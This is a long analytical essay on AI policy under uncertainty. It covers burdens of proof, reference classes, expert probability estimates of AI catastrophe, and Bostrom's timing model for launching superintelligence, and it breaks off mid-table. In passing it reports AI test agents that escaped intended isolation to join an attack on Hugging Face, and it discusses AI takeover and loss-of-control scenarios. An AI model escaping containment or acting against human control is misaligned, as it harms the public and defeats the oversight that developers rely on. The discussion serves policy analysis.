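Casper and colleagues' historical cases are about industries that used doubt to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both quotations, without names, beside one from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped delay action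 on smoking and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco comparison is limited because the industry was denying evidence that existed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence on AI catastrophe is much thinner, and people can sincerely find it weak. The ozone layer is a better comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and looked for it because of that prediction. But they could check by measuring the ozone, while AI researchers can look for warning signs but can't observe the catastrophe itself in time to prevent it.

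Both sides also use history selectively. Casado lists warnings that came to nothing, and Casper and colleagues list dangers that turned out to be real. Estimating how often such warnings come true would require a list of warnings compiled without knowing how each case ended, and neither side provides one.

Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering large models and reporting incidents, because these produce the missing evidence.

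The error-cost formula supports the distinction. In the earlier example, the ban had a threshold of 10%. If a reporting rule costs a thousandth as much as the ban but prevents a tenth as much harm, its threshold is about 0.1%, so someone who thinks AI is probably safe could still support it.

Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but their opponents can reply that rules pile up. Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy, makes this point in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), citing a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations. Even a cheap rule becomes costly if nobody removes it. Casper and colleagues say that process rules would lead to harsher ones only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is a fair reply to a related worry, but it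 doesn't deal with rules that outlive their purpose.

They also complained that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 proposal had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such ties should be disclosed, but they don't make the argument wrong. The same 17 and three others disclosed their company ties in a longer statement published in July 2025. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited scientific uncertainty, and they recommended requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices. They also observed that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. Arguments about AI catastrophe look weak by the standards of health policy but fairly ordinary by those of economic policy.

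By then the two camps nearly agreed on process rules. This doesn't settle the 2026 dispute, because pacing and bans are mostly substantive restrictions, and Casper and colleagues accept that missing evidence can be a reason to delay them.

Casado's claim in 2024 that AI's marginal risks were mostly hypothetical is harder to defend now that AI agents have carried out the Hugging Face attack. Counts of smaller harms are less informative. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. But people also used AI much more and may have reported problems more often, so the figures don't show that any given use became riskier.

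### Defaults in other industries

Many industries already put the burden of proof on the maker. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the limit. A drug company must test a new medicine and have a regulator approve the results before selling it. Operators of US nuclear reactors must show that the risk of damage to the reactor core is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Britain relies less on numbers and asks each operator for a safety case, a document that lists the hazards and argues that reducing them further would cost far more than it was worth.

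Most software has the opposite default. A company can release a new app without approval, and customers or the courts deal with problems afterwards. Behrens and Özcan find that AI governance is closer to this model and relies mainly on companies to govern themselves.

Thierer wants the law to treat innovations as "innocent until proven guilty", because engineers learn by trial and error and because the harm a restriction does is hard to see. For example, nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner. He therefore rejects, as a general rule for AI, the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to act against possible harms before anyone has proved them. He prefers remedies that come after the harm, such as lawsuits and product recalls. But he makes an exception for catastrophic or irreversible harms, among which he includes those from autonomous weapons.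 His disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is therefore partly about whether it belongs in that category. If they are right about the danger, his preferred remedies would fail, because, as Common Dreams argues, liability law assumes that someone can pay for the harm afterwards.

One problem with holding AI companies to the same rules as drug companies or reactor operators is that nobody yet knows how to meet the burden of proof for AI. The nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 is far too low to check by counting accidents, since the rule of three would require 30,000 reactor-years without one. Operators instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but AI has no equivalent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, writes that researchers have "no settled methods" for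 finding out whether more capable AI would try to weaken or escape human control. A law that required proof of safety now would therefore work as a ban, and a temporary pause that ended only with such proof could last indefinitely. Some people want a ban, but they should argue for it openly, because calling it a safety test suggests that a careful company could pass.

The editorial in Hindustan Times calls for verifiable evidence that companies' safety controls work. This is more achievable because a company can test whether a particular control stops a particular attack, even if it can't show that the whole system is safe.

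The other difficulty is that AI can be dangerous during testing. A drug company can give a new drug to a few volunteers, who bear most of the risk. But the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were test agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. Requiring a licence only for release might be too late, while requiring one before training would mean relying on predictions about a system that doesn't exist yet.

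The history of other industries is also a reason to doubt that AI's present default was a considered choice. Behrens and Özcan note that industries often adopted strict rules only after an accident had harmed the public. The United States passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. AI may likewise have software-style rules more because it hasn't yet had such an accident than because anyone has judged whether it could.

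### Is there a neutral default?

People who resist a change often feel they have nothing to prove because they are only asking to leave things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that this feeling is often status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with the reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

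Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias works on anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising it and lowering it would both be bad must believe that its present value is about the best available, and should explain why. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to proposals to raise human intelligence. People who think it would be harmful to make everyone slightly cleverer rarely want to make everyone slightly less clever, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence were already at the ideal level.

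The pace of AI progress can go up or down too. The length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and someone who opposes stretching that to ten months should say whether they would welcome four. The test is a problem for people who think a slowdown would be dangerous and a speed-up reckless, but not for the many opponents of pacing who would welcome four months or the many supporters who would welcome ten. The present pace results from competition between a few companies and the supply of chips and money. Nobody chose it, so it would be surprising if it were just right. People who defend it could still answer that changing the pace creates other problems, such as the difficulty of enforcing a slowdown, and Bostrom and Ord accept that such problems can justify keeping things as they are.

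The test is harder to apply to the choice between building and withholding AI, because "the status quo" has two meanings. Bostrom and Ord distinguish the present value of something from whatever would result if nobody intervened. These are nearly the same for human intelligence but very different for AI, which will keep improving if nobody intervenes. Withholding therefore preserves the present state of the world, while continuing to build preserves its present direction. Each side can call its own policy the status quo, so neither policy is a neutral default. If AI starts to speed up its own development, the pace will rise unless somebody acts, and a rule that holds it at today's level will be the more conservative choice.

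Bostrom and Ord also deny that uncertainty alone is a reason to keep the status quo. It favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, which is the comparison behind the error-cost formula. They add that unexpected benefits are easy to overlook. For example, a tribe of early human ancestors debating whether to become more intelligent couldn't have imagined literature or music.

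Bostrom and Ord's example assumed that the enhancement was medically safe, but safety is what people dispute about advanced AI. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) has argued that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose. They themselves mention an important limit, that the test is less informative about very large changes. The present value of something is unlikely to be better than every value close to it, but it is much more likely that the best value lies somewhere between the present one and an extreme. Superintelligence would be an extreme change, so someone who likes today's AI models but opposes superintelligence doesn't have to show that today's models are ideal, only that the expected harm overtakes the expected benefit somewhere on the way to superintelligence.

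## Can an event without precedent be given a probability?

The error-cost formula tells a regulator to restrict a system when the probability of danger is above a threshold, but the regulator has to get that probability from somewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can supply one worth acting on when the danger is human extinction. Both are computer scientists at Princeton. Their argument runs as follows:

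1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by past frequencies, by a theory or by a record of good judgement.
2. Nothing in the past resembles AI extinction closely enough to supply a frequency.
3. No accepted theory predicts it.
4. Nobody can have a record of good judgement about events of this kind.
5. So the published probabilities are guesses.
6. A government should not restrict people's freedom because of guesses that reasonable people can reject.
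7. So these probabilities should not lead governments to restrict AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group of past cases a reference class. No single class is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change a car insurer's estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

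A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen. They have also used data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The unknowns with AI are technical progress and how people govern it, and nobody has equations for those.

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, and found speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally killed everyone.

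They don't deny that a unique event can have a probability. They object that these particular probabilities lack support, and they think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, can be useful. They made the same argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan is also one of the many co-authors of Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which introduced a monthly survey of 339 experts. His participation is consistent with the argument, because the panel began with forecasts of AI's capabilities, adoption and impact, although it has since asked about catastrophe too.

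Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest at the end, where they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers objected that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that a policy raises it. They could answer that we can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is, but people who favour restrictions can say the same. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that people who want to limit freedom bear the burden of justifying a probability, which is a choice of default that statistics don't settle.

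### Does acting reveal a probability?

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that anyone who makes a decision about such an event implicitly gives it a probability. Suppose a regulator thinks a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so she should withhold a system if its probability of being dangerous is above 10%. If she allows the system but declines to estimate that probability, she has still acted like someone who puts it below 10%, and has only made her judgement harder to criticise.

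But we can't infer her credence from her action without knowing how bad she considers each kind of error. Someone with a credence of 20% would also allow the system if he thought a missed danger was only three times as bad as a false alarm, because his threshold would be 25%. Some decision rules don't use a single probability, so a person who follows one needn't have a precise credence at all.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the Bayesian view between the world wars, tied credences to bets. Suppose someone would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a catastrophe happens, and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. He would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return $1. To avoid a sure loss, his two prices have to add up to a dollar. But 1 cent and 99 cents pass this test as well as 50 and 50, so it can catch inconsistent credences without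 telling us which consistent ones to hold. (Bets are also an awkward way to measure a credence in extinction, since nobody would be left to collect.)

The Bayesian reply therefore answers the claim that an event without precedent can't have a probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask why other people should accept the number. A forecaster who says "10%" makes a judgement easier to criticise, which is useful, but doesn't give other people a reason to accept it.

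### Which past cases count?

Scott Alexander's exchange with Tyler Cowen produced two rival reference classes, the hundred or so inventions that didn't kill everyone and the dozen or so species that replaced their ancestors. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for turning such counts into probabilities, estimates the chance that an outcome will happen next time, given that it happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, as

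$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The inventions give a probability of $1/102$, or about 1%, and the species give $13/14$, or about 93%. Neither comparison is absurd, because advanced AI would be an invention and might also be a more intelligent successor. A forecaster who gives the inventions nine times as much weight as the species gets about 10%, and one who gives them 99 times as much gets about 2%. Either figure may look like the result of a calculation, but it mostly reflects a judgement about which comparison is better.

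Choosing a narrower class doesn't solve the problem. If we left out fire and the printing press and kept only inventions that pursue goals of their own, the class would be more like advanced AI but would have hardly any members, and the class of things exactly like advanced AI is empty.

When no reference class seems right, people often fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability if there is no reason to favour one. It works for dice because the faces of a die are physically alike. For AI, the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. Catastrophe gets a probability of 50% if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 67% if catastrophe is split into "extinction" and "permanent loss of control".

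The choice of time unit matters even more. Suppose one person knows nothing about the risk over the next hundred years and treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. On average she expects 50%. Another person knows nothing about the risk $h$ in each year and treats every value of that as equally likely. The risk over a century is then $1-(1-h)^{100}$, and its average is

$$\int_0^1 \left[1-(1-h)^{100}\right] dh = 1-\frac{1}{101} \approx 99\%.$$

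Two equally ignorant people can both treat the possibilities they list as equally likely, yet one arrives at 50% and the other at 99%. Laplace's rule has the same weakness, because it starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts earlier, because a probability needs an event to attach to and nobody can list all the disasters that advanced AI might cause. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US government already asks insurers for something similar. In 2024 it told them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta, but not the chance that anyone would set off the bomb. For an AI catastrophe, the chance is harder to estimate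 than the damage, and underwriters would have to judge it without records, as other forecasters do.

### The published estimates

For the latest round of its regular survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. It collected them in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

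The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers of the institute's newer panel to questions about catastrophe, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

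Two personal estimates drew attention in autumn 2026. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described an AI takeover as "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast.

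| Who, and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
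| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction through AI within a decade | Above 10% |
| Christiano, autumn 2026 | AI takeover if developers go as fast as possible | About 50% |

The rows describe different events. A takeover that left everyone alive would count for Christiano but not for Hubinger, and a disaster that killed a billion people would count for the 2026 panel without being an extinction. Other surveys set the bar much lower. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a late 2025 study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance, and its median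 superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters evidently don't think AI is harmless, even though they were much less worried about extinction in 2022.

The estimates also vary widely within each group. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. In the 2022 tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among AI experts and the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

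Wording and sampling also change the answers. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098, though the two dates should logically be close. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe loss of power at about 50%, which probably reflects who attends such events. People who answer a survey about AI may also differ from those who ignore it.

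Numbers can also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated this as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. A 10% risk is about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years, but about 2.5% a year if spread evenly to the end of 2030. Shendruk's main complaint is that such a figure sounds scientific although no data support it. Christiano would largely agree. In his lectures he said that there is no quantitative model or reference class, and that any number expresses "someone's subjective opinion". He still thinks developers should probably slow down now, because he finds the recent behaviour of AI systems alarming. He and Narayanan agree about where the numbers come from, so they must disagree about policy for some other reason.

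### A guess at the missing relative risk

The 2026 panel's estimates provide something close to the ratio that nobody can measure. Its members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, a relative risk of about 5. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, a relative risk of about 12.

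The panel's forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because the panel wasn't asked about a policy. Progress might be slow because the technology turns out to be difficult, which is different from governments holding back a technology that works. A slowdown in only some countries would be different again. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a 20% forecast gives a decision-maker little idea whether a particular action would change it. They want forecasters to estimate the chances under different policies.

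Low estimates have the same problem. One of Hanania's readers noted that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their optimism is not an argument against those restrictions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor added that "no safety measures" is hard even to define for AI, because companies make their products controllable partly to sell them.

### What a forecaster's record shows

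If nobody can check a forecast of extinction, perhaps we could trust people who have been right about other things. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

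The researchers in the December 2024 survey also forecast AI's progress in mathematics badly. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Shorter-term forecasts have done better. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for 2025 was a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

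Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of extinction in 2022, and they also underestimated AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while domain experts gave it 8.6%. This doesn't necessarily mean that superforecasters underestimated extinction too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, out of 172, with their beliefs about existential risk and found almost no correlation. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, because the questions also covered subjects such as climate technology. Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a modest link, but the results give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

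Predicting AI's capabilities and predicting its effects may be separate skills. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania credits AI insiders with correctly predicting how fast the technology would improve, but doubts that they have been right about how much it would transform the world. Todd, by contrast, expected capabilities to improve more slowly than they did, but was right that there would be no large effects on GDP and employment by now. Catastrophe depends on other questions, such as whether AI systems would act against people and whether anyone could stop them, and a good record of predicting benchmark results provides little evidence that a forecaster is right about either.

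Capability forecasts can change an estimate of catastrophe by changing the probability of rapid progress. Suppose someone accepts the 2026 panel's figures of a 2% chance of catastrophe if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress, her overall estimate is 4.4%. If the surprises in mathematics raise her chance of rapid progress to 70%, the estimate rises to 7.6%. She has learned that advanced AI may come sooner, but nothing new about how dangerous it is.

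Even a long record couldn't expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse using the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the exaggeration barely changes the score on those, so luck on the other events outweighs the difference. By the same scaling, it would take about 10,000 forecasts with the logarithmic score to catch someone who never went below 10%.

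The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to report a number from the high end of what seems plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor think this incentive and the social pressures among people who worry about AI push the estimates up. They decline to discuss reasons for underestimation, again because they think the burden falls on those who want restrictions. The mathematics forecasts suggest that such reasons are worth discussing.

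### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Having a theory doesn't remove the need for judgement. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years, and concluded that the danger was negligible. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford, pointed out that such a conclusion is only as reliable as the argument for it. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

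$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one argument of this kind in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If we would put the risk at one in 10,000 without the argument, the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. When a calculated risk is this small, nearly all the real risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. American scientists made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert.

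The same formula can be used to check claims that advanced AI is almost certainly safe. If an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million but has a 5% chance of being wrong, and we would put the risk at 10% if it were wrong, the overall risk is about 0.5%. The formula also applies to claims that catastrophe is nearly certain. If an argument puts the risk at 99% and has a 60% chance of being sound, and we would otherwise put the risk at 10%, the overall risk is about 63%.

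But the formula needs an estimate of the risk if the argument fails, and the theory can't help with that. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise observe that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that chance has to guess. The guess makes little practical difference for a particle collider as long as the resulting risk estimate stays tiny, but for AI it can determine whether to build or withhold the system.

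### Ranges instead of single numbers

A forecaster who can't defend one number can give a range. A forecaster who says "between 1% and 25%" admits more ignorance than one who says "10%", but still rules out near-certainty in either direction. The range covers the probabilities that the forecaster thinks the evidence leaves open. The middle half of the researchers surveyed in December 2024 also gave figures from 1% to 25%, but that spread reflects disagreement between people, many of whom may be confident in their own number.

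A single probability also doesn't show how firmly someone holds it. An insurer with 100,000 records and a person guessing about AI can both say 10%, but one surprising case will hardly change the insurer's estimate and might change the other person's a lot. The number can also be a misleading average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% will report about 10%, even though she doesn't think the risk is actually 10%.

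Evidence can narrow a range of probabilities or shift it. If someone puts the probability that a system is dangerous at between 1% and 25%, and an incident then occurs that is twice as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, Bayes' rule raises the range to about 2% to 40%. The range also widens, because the same evidence moves a middling probability by more points than a very low one. Someone who claims complete ignorance and gives a range of 0% to 100% can't learn in this way, because Bayes' rule leaves both ends unchanged whatever the evidence. To learn from evidence, they have to exclude the extremes, and where to draw the line is again a matter of judgement.

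A range of probabilities is enough for some decisions. Someone whose range is 1% to 25% can support the reporting rule, which has a 0.1% threshold, without choosing a single number. That range doesn't determine whether to support a ban, because the 10% threshold for a ban falls within it.

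## How do expected-value estimates turn guesses into advice?

Someone whose range of probabilities is too wide to settle whether to support a ban could try estimating what people stand to gain and lose under each option. To find an option's expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. A ticket with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of winning nothing has an expected value of $10, so someone who cares only about average winnings should pay up to $10 for it. The same calculation can be done even if the 10% and the $100 are guesses.

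The most discussed expected-value calculation for advanced AI is in Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which compares building it to undergoing risky surgery. Its models are simple enough to follow step by step, so we can see which guesses produce which advice.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, he supposes, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If it goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, which has probability $x$, everyone dies immediately. (This is narrower than catastrophe, which also includes a permanent loss of control that people survive.) Launching gives people a longer expected life when

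$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The 97% is the break-even risk, the probability of disaster at which the two options have equal expected value. Out of 100 worlds that launched at that risk, everyone would die in 97, and people would live 1,400 years in the other three. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would have had without the launch. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 33%.

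The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch. If a death rate stays constant, the average remaining life is 1 divided by the rate, so $m_0$ is 1/40 and $m_1$ is 1/1400. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the value of a year of life before and after. Then launching is better when

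$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

If success brings 60 years of life, the break-even risk is 33%, and it rises to 67% if each of those years is twice as good as a year now. A person who wants no extra years but expects success to make her remaining years twice as good should accept a risk of up to 50%.

These figures assume that everybody gets the benefit. One reader commenting online on Bostrom's paper questioned this, since rich people or rich countries might keep the new medicine for themselves. If one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be about 54 years and the break-even risk would fall to 25%. Another reader pointed out that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. The formula can't represent that outcome because it gives failure a value of zero. On the other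 hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher risk of misalignment.

### When to launch

A government or company could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of launching starts at $p_0$ and falls by a fixed proportion $g$ each year, which is a yearly measure of safety productivity. After $t$ years the risk is $p_0e^{-rt}$, where $r=-\ln(1-g)$. A person's expected remaining years are then

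$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. To get the longest expected life, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

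and then launch. If the risk is already below $p^*$, they should launch at once.

A single year of waiting shows why. Suppose the risk from launching now is 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. After a year the risk is 45%, but 2.5% of people have died in the meantime. A person's chance of surviving the year and the launch rises from 50% to about 54%, so waiting is better. If the risk were already 10%, a year would cut it to 9%, and that person's chance would fall from 90% to about 89%. With this rate of progress, $p^*$ is about 19%.

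Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting a year cuts it from 50% to 49.5%, which doesn't make up for the deaths during that year. If it falls by 90% a year, two years cut it from 50% to 0.5%, and a third would hardly help. The best waiting time is longest at rates in between, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but still takes a while. The table gives the best waiting time in four versions of the model when the initial risk is 50%.

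| Yearly fall in risk | Length of life only | 3% discounting added | Life after launch also twice as good | Risk aversion also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
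| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting here means caring less about a year of life just because it comes later. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%, which is why the second version has "never launch" where the first has "launch now". If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%. A large enough improvement in quality of life reverses the effect of discounting, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life.

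Risk aversion means that extra years count for less as a person gets more of them. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot, though the expected number of years is the same as if they didn't toss it. He models this by giving $x$ years of life a value proportional to $x^{0.74}$. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a 50% chance of doubling it is worth less than keeping the life one has. Risk aversion lengthens most of the waits slightly. If the risk falls by 10% a year from any starting point between 50% and 99%, the best plan in this version is still to launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%.

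The paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a more elaborate version. Bostrom divides the future into the time before a superintelligence exists and the time after it exists but before anyone deploys it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, then slow down as the easy problems run out. In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause before deployment is usually between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios it is also best to build the system much sooner. If it would normally take 20 years to build and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it right away and deploy it after 1.3 years.

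The pause lengths deserve a closer look. The paper's main table for this model has 44 pauses of more than zero length, and 32 of them last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Those are exactly the moments at which he assumed that progress would slow down. The advice to pause briefly is therefore mostly his guess about how long the easy safety research will last. He has a sensible reason for expecting a burst of progress, but nothing that tells us whether it would last four months or four years. (In a further version, safety tests reveal how dangerous the system is, and the best plan is a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date.)

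### Which inputs has anyone measured?

| Input | Values in the paper | Basis |
|---|---|---|
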